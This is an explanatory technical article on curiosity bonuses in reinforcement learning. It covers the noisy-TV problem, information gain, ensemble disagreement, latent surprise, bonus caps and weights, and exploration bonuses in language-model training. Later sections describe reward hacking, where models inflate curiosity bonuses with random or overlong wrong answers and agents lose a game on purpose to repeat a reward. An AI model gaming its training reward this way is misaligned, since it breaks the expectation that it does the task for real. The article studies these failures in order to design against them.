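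In other studies, both learning progress and novelty influenced exploration. Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found that people stayed longer with a sequence of events when they were making more progress on it. Expected progress and how new an option looked both influenced what they chose to try next. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, reported similar influences in 102 children playing a hiding game.

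People can also get caught by something very like a noisy TV. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, had people click through a network of 61 images in search of a prize. One action led into a set of 50 images. There, two of the three available actions jumped to another of the 50 at random, and the third always led back out. The network had three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but each participant could in practice reach only one, and which one varied between participants. Each person had to find a prize five times, and the analysis covered 57 people.

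People who found the 2-franc prize had good reason to look for a better one. They kept searching the random part, and their searches did not get shorter over the remaining four rounds. Some people who had found the 4-franc prize also kept visiting the random part, although they had nothing more to gain. Afterwards, 30 of the 57 could draw the whole route to the prize and most of the rest knew much of it, so they were not simply lost.

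Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted learning agents, each with a different reward, to these choices. The agent that sought rarely visited images matched people best, ahead of agents that sought information gain or surprise. The researchers expect the result for information gain to extend to learning progress, because both rewards fade as the agent's model improves. They regard the fitted model, which has about 30 adjustable parameters, as a summary of the behaviour and don't claim that it describes the mental processes behind it.

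Differences in design could explain why the two experiments seem to conflict. Players in the monster game learned after every guess whether they were right, so they could see whether they were improving. The image network gave no such feedback, and its random part had 50 images, so each one stayed fairly new for a long time. Participants were also looking for money that might have been hidden there. A fairer test of curiosity alone would have offered no money.

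## Reward information gain or disagreement between models

Learning progress is only an indirect measure of what an agent has learned, because it measures the model's errors and not the agent's beliefs. An agent that assigns probabilities to the ways its world might work can measure how much an observation changes those probabilities. This change is called the information gain. An agent rewarded for information gain earns a reward from a coin flip only while it still has something to learn about the coin.

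### Separate the information from the noise

Let θ stand for whatever the agent doesn't know about how the environment works, such as the chance that the coin tile shows a 1. The information gain from an observation x is, as before, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's posterior over θ from its prior. Its average over everything the agent might see is

expected information gain = average of [log p(θ given x) − log p(θ)]

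By Bayes' rule, p(θ given x)/p(θ) equals p(x given θ)/p(x), so this is also

average of [log p(x given θ) − log p(x)]

The average of −log p(x) is the entropy of the agent's forecast, or how much surprise it expects. The average of −log p(x given θ) is the entropy that would remain if the agent already knew θ, which is the noise. Rearranging gives

entropy of the forecast = expected entropy of the noise + expected information gain

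A surprisal bonus rewards the agent for both terms on the right, and an information-gain bonus only for the second.

Suppose the agent starts out treating every value of the coin tile's bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its forecast for the first flip is fifty-fifty, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy of a coin's flip, averaged over all possible biases, is exactly 0.5 nats. The difference, 0.193 nats, is the information the agent expects to gain about the bias from the first flip. The table shows how this gain changes if the coin is fair and the agent has seen equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

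| Flips already seen | Expected surprise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 0.0005 |

After n flips, with n large, the expected information gain from the next flip is about 1/(2(n+1)). With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays on the tile forever can expect a total discounted reward of about 69 if it is rewarded for surprisal, but only about 1.7 if it is rewarded for information gain.

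If the corridor also had ten panels, each permanently showing a 0 or a 1 that the agent can't guess, the first look at each panel would yield 0.693 nats of both surprise and information, and later looks would yield nothing. An agent rewarded for information gain would read all ten panels before going to the tile, but one rewarded for surprisal would have no reason to read any, because the tile gives it the same reward as a new panel at every step.

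More noise can raise surprise while lowering information gain. In a worked example from *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026), an agent tracks a hidden quantity, such as its position, with a sensor that gets noisier as the agent moves away. The agent's belief has a variance of 2 before the next reading. If the agent stays put, the sensor's noise has a variance of 1 and the reading provides ½ ln(3/1), or 0.55 nats, of information. If it moves, the noise variance is 5 and the reading provides ½ ln(7/5), or 0.17 nats. Moving also raises the entropy of the reading from 1.97 to 2.39 nats, so an agent rewarded for surprise would move even though it would learn less.

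A second formula for information gain is the entropy of the agent's beliefs before an observation minus their entropy afterwards. Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021) explains that the statistician Dennis Lindley averaged this drop over the possible results of an experiment. The two formulas agree on average but can differ for a single observation. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of one hypothesis and then sees something that favours its rival by nine to one. Its beliefs move to fifty-fifty and their entropy rises by 0.37 nats, so under the second formula the agent loses reward for discovering that it may have been wrong. The first formula, the divergence, gives 0.51 nats and can never be negative. As with the earlier bonuses, a designer who uses the entropy drop shouldn't clip its negative values to zero.

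### When the information runs out

If the agent considers a finite list of possibilities, the total information it can expect to gain is at most the entropy of its prior, since its remaining uncertainty can't fall below zero. For a tile whose bias is equally likely to be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the limit is ln 11, or 2.40 nats, however long the agent watches. The entropy bound also holds for a countably infinite list, as long as the prior has finite entropy.

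The total information gain from a continuous bias has no such limit, because the agent can always estimate the bias more precisely. The expected total grows roughly as half the natural logarithm of the number of flips, reaching about 1.9 nats after 100 flips, 4.2 after 10,000 and 6.5 after a million. The tile's bonus therefore never quite reaches zero, but it soon becomes too small to outweigh almost anything else.

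These totals are averages over the worlds the agent thinks possible, and they can be badly wrong if the real world isn't among them. Suppose the agent believes that the tile shows a 1 either 20% or 80% of the time, but the coin is actually fair. Each flip multiplies or divides the odds between the two hypotheses by four, so the agent's beliefs swing back and forth. In 10,000 flips they return to fifty-fifty about 80 times on average. The steps into and out of that point alone add up to more than 30 nats of apparent information, although the prior's entropy was only 0.69 nats. Because neither hypothesis is true, the agent keeps earning reward from random flips, which is the noisy-TV problem again.

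### Knowledge-seeking agents

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent with no task reward at all, whose only aim is to explore its world as well as possible. The agent gives each hypothesis ν about the world a weight w, and forecasts an observation e by averaging:

ξ(e) = sum over all hypotheses of w × ν(e)

The agent seeks observations to which the average of its models' predictions gives a low probability. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes two versions, one with the reward −ξ(e) and one with −log ξ(e), where ξ(e) is the probability that this average gives to observation e.

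This is sound in a deterministic world, where every hypothesis gives each observation a probability of 0 or 1. There is no noise, so an observation can be uncertain only because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is right. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that seeking entropy and seeking information are then the same. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both kinds of agent approach the best possible behaviour in every deterministic computable world.

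In a random world, the noise term returns, and the 2011 agent may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", as Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, replaced surprise with information gain and allowed any countable list of random worlds. They showed that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids traps it could never leave. In the interview, Orseau said that an agent rewarded only for correct predictions might instead jump into a trap where every observation is the same.

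Orseau also argued that an agent can't fake knowledge by manipulating its surroundings, because it already knows whatever it puts there. This is an advantage over rewarding surprise, which an agent can produce at will by pressing a button. However, the argument applies to exact information gain, which needs a correct set of hypotheses and exact updates.

Aslanides and colleagues tested small versions of these agents in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. One tile was a dispenser that gave a reward at random, with probability 0.75. In the first set of tests, the agent knew everything except the dispenser's location. Once it found the dispenser, the only remaining uncertainty was whether the dispenser would give a reward next. The agents rewarded for surprise stayed there, and would have collected more of the dispenser's rewards than the agent rewarded for information gain. That agent had nothing left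 to learn and wandered at random, so it explored slightly more of the maze.

In the second set of tests, each agent also had to learn the layout and each tile's chance of paying out. The information-seeking agent explored far more than the others. It came across the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440. It kept gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because its estimate of each tile's payout chance could always improve. The first set of tests corresponds to the finite list, and the second to the continuous bias.

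### Noise should never make exploration more attractive

These agents are rewarded for gaining knowledge, but noise also makes exploration less useful to an agent rewarded only for its task. Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, proved this for a slot-machine problem in which each machine's average payout drifts over time and the agent sees only noisy individual payouts.

The proof considers one machine. At each step, the agent either plays it or retires for good on a fixed salary. The salary at which the agent is indifferent between the two can be written as

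break-even salary = estimated payout + exploration bonus

The bonus is the value of being able to learn more before deciding. Piray proved that, for a given amount of current uncertainty, the bonus never rises as the observations get noisier and never falls as the drift gets faster.

Adding noise to an agent's observations of a machine cannot make the option of learning more valuable. An agent with clear observations could add random numbers to them itself and follow any strategy available at the noisier machine, so it can do at least as well. Drift increases that value because it keeps creating something new to learn, and the agent can stay if the news is good or retire if it is bad.

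The theorem covers Gaussian noise and drift with known variances. Always playing the machine with the highest break-even salary is guaranteed to be best only if machines don't change while the agent isn't playing them. The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty still matters to the designer of a curious agent, because common exploration rules add a bonus for both. Treating θ as fixed is also a weakness if the pattern in a corridor slowly changes, because the agent becomes too sure of what it learned long ago and stops checking.

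### Measure the change in a network's weights

A neural network has no list of hypotheses, so its designer has to approximate information gain. Houthooft and colleagues introduced one method, Variational Information Maximizing Exploration (VIME), in 2016. VIME treats the weights of the dynamics model as the unknown θ. The model keeps a probability distribution for each weight, usually a Gaussian with its own mean and spread, instead of a single value. After a transition, the agent updates these distributions and gets a bonus equal to the divergence of the new ones from the old.

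For a small change in the mean of one weight, with the spread roughly constant, the divergence is about

(change in mean)² / (2 × variance)

The coin tile's only unknown is its bias. After n flips, another flip moves the estimate by about 0.5/n, while the variance of the agent's belief is about 0.25/n. With these values, the formula gives 1/(2n), which agrees with the exact result.

This works because the variance and the size of each move in the mean shrink together, which may not happen in an approximate model. If training leaves the standard deviation at 0.1 and each flip keeps moving the mean by 0.05, the divergence stays at 0.125 per flip, and the agent keeps collecting a reward for fluctuations in its own model. A designer can check for this by training the model on a known source of noise and confirming that the bonus falls towards zero.

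Another drawback is the computation needed to update the model for every new transition, as Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*. Training on a whole batch at once takes less computation, but it gives only one number for the entire batch. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) explain in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* that this number can't be used to tell which of the agent's experiences were informative.

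### Let several models disagree

A cheaper approximation is to reward disagreement among several ordinary models, which Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed in 2019. The following year, Sekar and colleagues used this bonus in Plan2Explore, where the agent plans its exploration inside a world model. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, ran Plan2Explore with this training loop:

1. The agent acts in the environment and stores what happens.
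2. Every 100 steps, it trains a world model that compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers.
3. It also trains five small networks, each of which predicts the next list from the current one and the action. All five get the same data and differ only in their random starting weights.
4. Starting from stored situations, the agent imagines 15 steps ahead in the world model. At each imagined step, the bonus is the variance of the five predictions.
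5. The agent adjusts its policy to earn more of this bonus, then goes back to the environment.

Unlike a prediction-error agent, an agent rewarded for disagreement between its models can calculate its bonus before it sees the outcome, so it can plan a route to a place where the models disagree.

On the coin tile, suppose each member trains on its own resample of the n flips seen so far, drawn at random with repeats allowed. Each predicts the average of its sample, and these averages differ by a variance of about 0.25/n. The members end up agreeing on 0.5, and the bonus fades even though none of them can predict the next flip. If V is the variance between members and σ² the variance of the noise, the information gain for Gaussian predictions is roughly

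½ ln(1 + V/σ²)

With V = 0.25/n and σ² = 0.25, this is again about 1/(2n).

Disagreement alone omits the division by σ², so it grows with the noise. The agent learns no more from a tile that shows 0 or 10 than from one that shows 0 or 1, but the disagreement about the first tile is a hundred times larger and takes 2,500 flips, rather than 25, to fall to 0.01. A designer should therefore test a disagreement bonus on noise as strong as the agent will meet, or divide the bonus by a noise estimate for each place.

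### What happens when the agent can switch on the noise

Early evidence for disagreement included a test much like the handwritten-digit test described earlier, in which an image of a 1 leads to a random digit. Mazzaglia and colleagues adapted it and divided the bonus for the random transition by the bonus for a predictable one. With disagreement, the ratio ended up close to 1, so the randomness no longer earned extra reward. The ratio stayed higher for random network distillation and for prediction error with inverse-dynamics features.

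They then tested agents on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. An extra control changed an irrelevant number at random. In one version the car froze while the agent used this control, and in the other it coasted without power. The agents had no task reward. The table gives the percentage of 100 regions of position and speed that each agent visited, averaged over eight runs.

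| Bonus | No noise | Noise, car frozen | Noise, car coasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIME | 89.6 | 69.4 | 84.1 |
| Disagreement | 90.9 | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| Prediction error, inverse-dynamics features | 91.8 | 28.8 | 17.3 |
| Random network distillation | 67.4 | 30.8 | 28.4 |
| None (random actions) | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.6 |

The first two agents held up far better than the next two. They still lost roughly a quarter of their coverage in the frozen version, but so did the agent that acted at random. The loss therefore doesn't show that the noise attracted them, and may only reflect the time when the car couldn't move. The noise was also a single number between −1 and 1, which is much easier to average out than a screen of changing pixels.

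### Reward each discovery once

Plan2Explore scores every imagined step separately. If the five networks disagree about one junction in a maze, a plan that visits it fifteen times earns fifteen bonuses, even though the first visit might resolve the disagreement. Information gain doesn't have this problem, because each observation in a sequence counts only for what it adds to those before it.

Joseph and colleagues built this into Conditional Information Gain, or CIG. For each imagined step, the agent records how far each network's prediction is from the average of all five. If the pattern of differences resembles the pattern at an earlier step, the two steps probably concern the same gap in the agent's knowledge. The bonus is

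log(disagreement + noise level − the part that earlier steps explain)

Take a noise level of 0.1 and a junction where the disagreement is 1. The first visit earns log 1.1, which is 0.10. If the second visit has exactly the same pattern, earlier steps explain 1²/1.1, or 0.91, of it. That leaves 0.19, and the bonus is −1.66. A place where the networks agree completely earns log 0.1, which is −2.30. So the second visit is worth little more than a visit to somewhere the agent already knows. A different junction with an unrelated pattern would earn the full 0.10. (The zero point doesn't matter here, since every plan has the same number of steps.)

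Five networks only roughly represent everything an agent might believe. If they are treated as the only possibilities, the agent can only learn which of the five is right, which provides at most ln 5, or 1.6 nats, of information. One detailed observation could provide all of it and leave no reward for the rest of the plan. Joseph and colleagues avoid this by adding up the disagreement over all the numbers in a prediction, but the total is no longer formally linked to information gain. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the version without this step soon stopped reaching new areas.

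They compared seven methods on twelve tasks, with five runs each and no task reward during training. Five of the tasks had noise triggered by the agent's actions, such as floor colours that changed whenever it used its "drop" action. On the three noisy tasks in small grid worlds, only CIG and Plan2Explore kept finding the goal, and CIG found it more often. The other five methods almost stopped finding it. These included random network distillation, inverse-dynamics features and a method that multiplied disagreement by a separate novelty bonus.

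Joseph and colleagues call both successful methods immune to this noise by construction. But when the maze walls changed colour at random, Plan2Explore covered less of the four-legged robot's maze than before, while CIG kept nearly all of its coverage. In one grid world without noise, an agent that sought varied states solved the task about twice as often as CIG, but this advantage vanished once the researchers added noise.

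### Models that agree wrongly or disagree for too long

Disagreement is a good measure of ignorance only if the members differ wherever the agent is ignorant, and they may not. For example, if the first three flips of the fair coin tile come up the same, as happens one time in four, every resample of those flips is identical, so all members make the same prediction and the bonus is zero. An agent with a uniform prior would still expect to gain 0.084 nats of information from the next flip.

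The loop above trains every member on the same data. Five networks that have each learned the average of the same flips will agree, however few flips there were. Any disagreement comes from differences in their starting weights that training hasn't yet removed. That disagreement can still be useful in places the agent has never visited, where training hasn't made the networks agree. But similar networks may also extrapolate in similar ways, and the agent would then treat an unexplored corridor as familiar.

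A shared limitation has the same effect. If none of the members receives the previous digit, or all are too small to represent the rule, they all come to predict 0.5 on the strictly alternating tile, and the agent stops seeking it out. Logging the prediction error helps here too, because high error with low disagreement means that either the outcome is random or the members are all missing the same pattern. The repetition test described earlier distinguishes the two. Varying the networks' sizes, inputs and training samples makes shared mistakes less likely.

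The opposite failure occurs when noise keeps producing unfamiliar images. The members have to learn that the current image says nothing about the next one, and until they do, each new image can make them disagree. The size of the effect is easy to estimate for linear models that predict one random pixel from k others. With n training examples, where n is much larger than k, their predictions differ by a variance of about

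(k + 1) × 0.25/n

With no irrelevant inputs, this falls to 0.01 after 25 examples. With 10 irrelevant inputs it takes 275 examples, and with 10,000 it takes about 250,000. Neural networks may need more or fewer, depending on how they generalise. The extra examples needed when there are more irrelevant inputs could explain why rewarding disagreement worked despite noise in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' grid worlds but failed in Mario, where random pixels filled the screen.

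### Surprise about a hidden state

Some recent methods measure a change in belief about something other than the model's weights, which avoids both the computation of updating weights and the need for several models. Mazzaglia and colleagues call their version latent Bayesian surprise. Its world model summarises each outcome in a hidden variable z. One network predicts z from the state and action, a second infers z after also seeing the outcome, and a third reconstructs the outcome from z. The bonus is the divergence of the second network's distribution over z from the first's.

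This bonus resembles information gain, but the weights stay the same throughout the calculation, so it measures how much the agent learned about what just happened. That may tell the agent nothing about the environment's rules. On the coin tile, suppose z records the digit. The agent gives 0 and 1 equal probability before the flip and is certain of the digit afterwards. The divergence is therefore ln 2, or 0.693 nats, on every flip for ever, the same as the surprisal bonus that caused the original problem.

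Yet both research groups report that such agents resist noise. In the digit test, the ratio for latent Bayesian surprise also settled near 1. On Mountain Car, the agent covered 91.8% of the regions without noise, 82.4% when the control froze the car and 87.0% when it let the car coast. Its results were the best in both noisy versions. Tinker and colleagues trained similar agents, using what they call hidden state curiosity, in mazes where walls near the wrong exits changed colour at every step. They trained 360 agents of each type. The random colours did not measurably harm agents with hidden state curiosity, but they significantly reduced the success of agents rewarded for prediction error, some of which circled in front of the walls.

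The likely explanation is that the model learned to leave the noise out of z. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β × divergence

so storing a random digit in z makes the reconstruction better but adds to the divergence. For a single digit and squared error, the best tradeoff is to ignore the digit completely when β is 0.5 or more. The bonus on the tile is then zero. Below 0.5, z begins to carry some of the digit, and as β approaches zero the bonus rises towards 0.693.

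The resistance therefore depends on how β is tuned. If the tile shows 0 or 10, the reconstruction error is a hundred times larger and β must be at least 50 to keep the digit out. A very large β would probably also weaken the bonus in places the agent has yet to learn, because it penalises any gap between the two distributions. Tinker and colleagues found their settings through extensive trial and error, and they leave the effect of β and image size on noise resistance to later research. They also limited the hidden-state bonus to between 0 and 1, which caps the bonus the agent can get from any source of noise.

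Tasks sometimes require information about a hidden state. Corva's examples are walking closer to read a sign and switching on a light before searching a room. If the sign shows which exit is open today, reading it may teach the agent nothing about the rules of the building, so a bonus for information about those rules would soon stop rewarding the agent for reading it. A bonus for information about the hidden state would keep rewarding the agent for reading a new sign every day, but it could also keep rewarding the agent for watching a screen of random digits.

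## Limit how far curiosity can outweigh the task

Every bonus described so far can reward noise if its conditions fail, for example if a variance estimate is too low. Depending on how the agent combines the bonus with the task reward, the same flawed bonus may delay the agent by a few steps or keep it from its task permanently.

### When a small bonus wins

Suppose a goal is ten steps from the coin tile, and reaching it gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. At a discount factor of 0.99, the goal is worth 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90, to an agent standing on the tile. With a plain prediction-error bonus and a weight of 0.1, each step on the tile adds 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. That is a fortieth of the task reward, but staying forever is worth 2.5, so the agent's best plan is never to leave. Heading for the goal is better than staying only if the weight is below about 0.036.

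Capping the bonus at each step helps only if the cap is below 0.009, which is the value the agent loses by reaching the goal one step later. With a cap of 0.02, the tile is still worth 2.

A cap on the total bonus per episode is easier to set. If the cap is 0.1, the tile gives a bonus four times and then stops, so the agent watches four flips and walks to the goal. The agent needs to observe how much bonus is left, because otherwise it can't tell whether the tile will still give one.

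### Choose the weight and change it during training

A curiosity weight that helps on one task can hurt on another. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared agents on Atari games with and without a random network distillation bonus. The bonus helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, but in James Bond the agent trained only on the game's points did much better. The paper's explanation is that every place is new at the start of training, so an agent may pursue novelty instead of task rewards that are easy to find. Designers usually tune a fixed weight by hand, but *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the right balance may also vary across states and stages of training.

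Decaying the weight on curiosity over time, which Caron and colleagues allow for, can make a trap temporary instead of permanent. If the weight in the example starts at 0.1 and halves every 10,000 steps, it falls to 0.025 after 20,000 steps, which is below 0.036, so the goal becomes the better choice. But setting the schedule requires guessing how long exploration will take. If the weight decays too far before the agent finds the goal, the agent loses its incentive to keep searching.

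Chen and colleagues instead use task performance to set the balance between curiosity and the task. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), trains one policy on the task reward alone and another on the sum of the task and curiosity rewards. It requires the second policy to earn as much task reward as the first. When the second policy falls short, EIPO raises a multiplier α, and the task reward is weighted by 1 + α. The two policies take turns acting, and each also learns from the other's experience. EIPO matched the better agent in both Montezuma's Revenge and James Bond, and its gains were consistent across 61 Atari games.

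But the requirement gives no protection until one of the policies earns some task reward. Until then, both score zero, so an agent that spends all its time in front of a noisy TV satisfies the constraint.

### Normalise the bonus

It is hard to choose a weight for the curiosity bonus without knowing how large the bonus will be. Prediction errors vary greatly between environments and during training, so *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns. This allows the same weight to be used in several games.

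Normalising the bonus by a running estimate of its size can also undo the fading that designers rely on. If every bonus falls by 90%, the estimate eventually falls too, and the normalised bonus returns to its old level. This also amplifies any noise left in the bonus. A designer who wants curiosity to fade therefore has to reduce the bonus's weight or stop updating the estimate.

In *Venture* (November 2026), Yardımcı adds a novelty reward to the training of a robot policy that takes camera images and instructions and outputs movements. Because a robot might drop an object or leave its workspace just because doing so is new, Yardımcı set the weight so that the novelty reward in an average episode would be a tenth of the reward for one success. In a replay of 900 stored episodes, the size of the novelty return depended on the starting values for normalisation. It stayed near or below the target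 when the first batch of data set those values, but would have averaged 2.3 to 2.9 times the reward for a success with a starting mean of zero and variance of one.

The target is an average, so a single episode can exceed it. If the novelty scores followed a bell curve, an episode whose scores stayed five standard deviations above the mean would earn about 1.25 times the reward for a success, at least until the running averages caught up.

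The first simulated runs showed no sign that the novelty reward helped exploration. On 65 tasks that the robot could not do at the start, it succeeded in 3 of 1,156 training episodes with the reward and 5 of 1,106 without it. The reward did not visibly harm old skills either. On ten tasks left out of training, the starting policy succeeded in 74 of 100 episodes, and the final policies succeeded in 75 with the reward and 66 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Each condition had only one training run, so it is too early to tell whether the reward was too weak or novelty was the wrong thing to reward.

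### Value the task and the bonus separately

Many agents learn a value estimate, a forecast of the return from the current state. Because returns are sums of rewards, an agent can learn one estimate for the task reward and another for the bonus, then add them. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* found no benefit from the split alone. The split is useful because it lets the two rewards have different discount factors.

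Suppose the goal is now 500 steps from the tile and the weight is lower, at 0.01, so each flip gives a reward of 0.0025.

| Discount factors | Tile, for ever | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for both | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| 0.999 for both | 2.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 for the bonus, 0.999 for the task | 0.25 | 0.61 |

The last row is the only one where going to the goal is better than staying for ever. Even there, the agent may put off leaving, because one more flip adds 0.0025 to its return and the delay in reaching the goal reduces it by only 0.0006.

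In Montezuma's Revenge, raising the discount factor for the task reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but then raising it for the curiosity bonus as well made the score worse. When the bonus was the only reward, agents found more rooms with the higher discount factor. A long horizon for curiosity seems to be a problem mainly when curiosity competes with a task.

Estimating the two returns separately also allows one to stop at the end of a game while the other continues. The task return stops at "game over", because otherwise the agent could collect an early reward, lose on purpose and repeat. The intrinsic return continues into the next game, so a failed jump doesn't cut off the reward for later discoveries. In Montezuma's Revenge, this increased the number of rooms found and left the score about the same. Continuing the intrinsic return after a failure makes sense in a simulator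 that can easily be restarted, but much less sense for a robot that can break.

### Exploration bonuses for language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began adding exploration bonuses to the training of language models. In the usual set-up, a model writes several answers to a maths problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the better answers more likely. Models trained this way tend to settle early on a few patterns of reasoning. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists attempts to prevent this with bonuses, including ones based on entropy, random network distillation and the novelty of a model's internal representations. The weights on these bonuses are often small. For example, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) standardises its bonuses and multiplies them by 0.1.

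Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, present a method called Curiosity-Driven Exploration, which rewards a model for answers that it finds improbable itself. A model writes text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each. The bonus B is the average of −log(probability) over the answer's tokens, and

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

Here, r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, ω is a weight that changes during training, and the experiments used κ = 3 and α = 1. With ω = 1, a correct answer gets a reward between 1 and 1.33, and a wrong one gets between −1 and −0.67, so the reward for a wrong answer stays negative however strange the answer is.

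That protection can fail because the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation to get a score, and makes answers with positive scores more likely. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong, seven earn a bonus of 0.1, and the strangest earns 0.33. All eight rewards are negative, but the strangest answer gets a score of +2.6. A single correct answer among seven wrong ones would get the same score if there were no bonuses.

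Dai and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model and tested it on four sets of maths problems. The bonus raised average accuracy from 48.2% to 50.6%. On AIME, a hard competition for school students, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on both the 2024 and the 2025 problems. Each year has only 30 problems, so this is less than one extra problem solved per run through the set. The gain was larger with 16 attempts at each problem. On the 2024 set, the share of problems the model solved at least once rose from 41.9% to 48.5%.

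The curiosity bonus improved average accuracy only when its weight decreased during training. A constant weight gave 48.2%, the same as no bonus, while a linear decay gave 48.7% and a cosine decay gave 49.7%. The best result came from a high weight early in training followed by a sudden drop.

A second version of the method trains several value estimates on different samples of the model's answers and rewards disagreement among them. The estimates predict whether a partly written answer will turn out to be correct, so they disagree most about kinds of answer the model has seldom tried. This bonus is also capped, at a third of the size of the answer's ordinary training signal. With 4 or 16 estimates, average accuracy rose from 46.5% to about 48.5%, but two estimates made almost no difference. The bonus shrank by itself during training, as expected for a measure of missing experience.

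### Noise the model makes itself

Dai and colleagues warn that a bonus for improbable text can reward text that is merely bad. Without the cap, a model choosing tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would earn a bonus of 11.5 per token, while a fluent answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9 would earn 0.1 per token.

This is the surprisal bonus that held the agent on the coin tile, applied to the model's own words, but the randomness has a different source. As Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, so all the randomness is in the model's choices. There would be no disagreement between dynamics models to measure here, because each token's effect on the text is already known.

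Averaged over the model's own answers, the bonus per token measures how random its choices are. The model can therefore raise the bonus anywhere by choosing more randomly, without finding a noisy television. Training can reduce this randomness, unlike the randomness of a coin flip. Rewarding one strange sentence makes it more probable, so its bonus falls, but choosing randomly among a great many strange sentences keeps the bonus high. In the run with a constant weight, the randomness of the model's choices fluctuated throughout.

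### Reward novelty only in correct answers

When a checker can recognise correct answers, the curiosity bonus can be limited to those answers, a protection that isn't available in a maze. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, reward an answer for differing from the others in its group. They tried giving this bonus to all answers, to wrong answers only and to correct answers only. When wrong answers could earn it, the model collected more of it by writing longer and longer text, and accuracy fell badly. A penalty for length stopped the growth but left accuracy poor. Restricting the bonus to correct answers avoided both problems.

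The paper also presents a theorem that its bonus leaves the best policy unchanged at any fixed weight. The theorem relies on rewarding the agent for the change in diversity at each token, so that the intermediate terms cancel. But by the paper's own calculation, the sum still contains the diversity of the finished answer. Suppose a wrong answer has a diversity of 0.9 and a correct one 0.1, and only the correct one receives a task reward of 1. With a weight of 2 and no discounting, the wrong answer receives 1.8 in total and the correct one 1.2. The restriction of the bonus to correct answers prevents this, not the theorem.

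*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also gives the bonus only to correct answers, and adds it after GRPO has standardised the rewards, so the standardisation cannot magnify a small bonus. The bonus is one minus the answer's similarity to the closest earlier answer to the same problem. With a model of 1.7 billion parameters, the novelty reward raised average accuracy on six sets of problems by 4.0 percentage points, and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 4.2 points. The full method raised average accuracy from 47.1% to 52.0% and the share solved from 66.4% to 73.2%.

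Under this restriction, no answer earns the novelty bonus when every answer is wrong, so the bonus cannot help a model find its first success. For such problems, the second part of ExTra restarts the model from a promising piece of an earlier attempt. Venture, by contrast, rewards novelty before any success, so its main protection is the small weight on that reward.

### What a cap cannot do

A cap limits the harm from a bad bonus, but it interrupts learning as readily as it interrupts watching noise. With a weight of 0.1, four coin flips use up the whole allowance of 0.1 per episode, and so does one pass through the unlearned corridor.

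Experiments in *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) show the same limit in language models. They use MERCI, a method that estimates how often the model has been at a similar point in its reasoning. At each visit, MERCI makes 20 coin flips, recorded as +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict them. The best prediction for each flip is its average over all visits to that point, and after n visits the expected square of that average is 1/n. The size of the network's output therefore indicates how rare the point is.

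MERCI caps the bonus so that it can raise a good answer's training signal by at most half and cancel at most half of a bad answer's penalty. If all answers are equally wrong, the signal is zero and so is the bonus, which closes the gap described above. Before the cap applies, three filters keep only the rarest tokens, drop isolated ones, and remove the bonus from irrelevant material such as repetition, needless code and odd characters.

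Without that last filter, the model averaged 38.9% accuracy even with the cap still in place, compared with 40.5% for plain GRPO, which has no bonus, and 42.2% for the complete method. Zhang and colleagues had to decide by hand what counted as irrelevant, such as code in a maths problem that the model must solve without tools. In a programming task, code would be the answer.

Another option is to train the model people will use without the bonus. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) reports that adding a novelty bonus directly to the reward made answers more varied but damaged the model's general knowledge, which the reward did not protect. It proposes training a separate explorer with the bonus and discarding its failed attempts. A second model learns from the remaining solutions and then trains on correctness alone. If the explorer produces mostly noise, the main harm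 is wasted computation.

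## Test whether the agent learns or only watches noise

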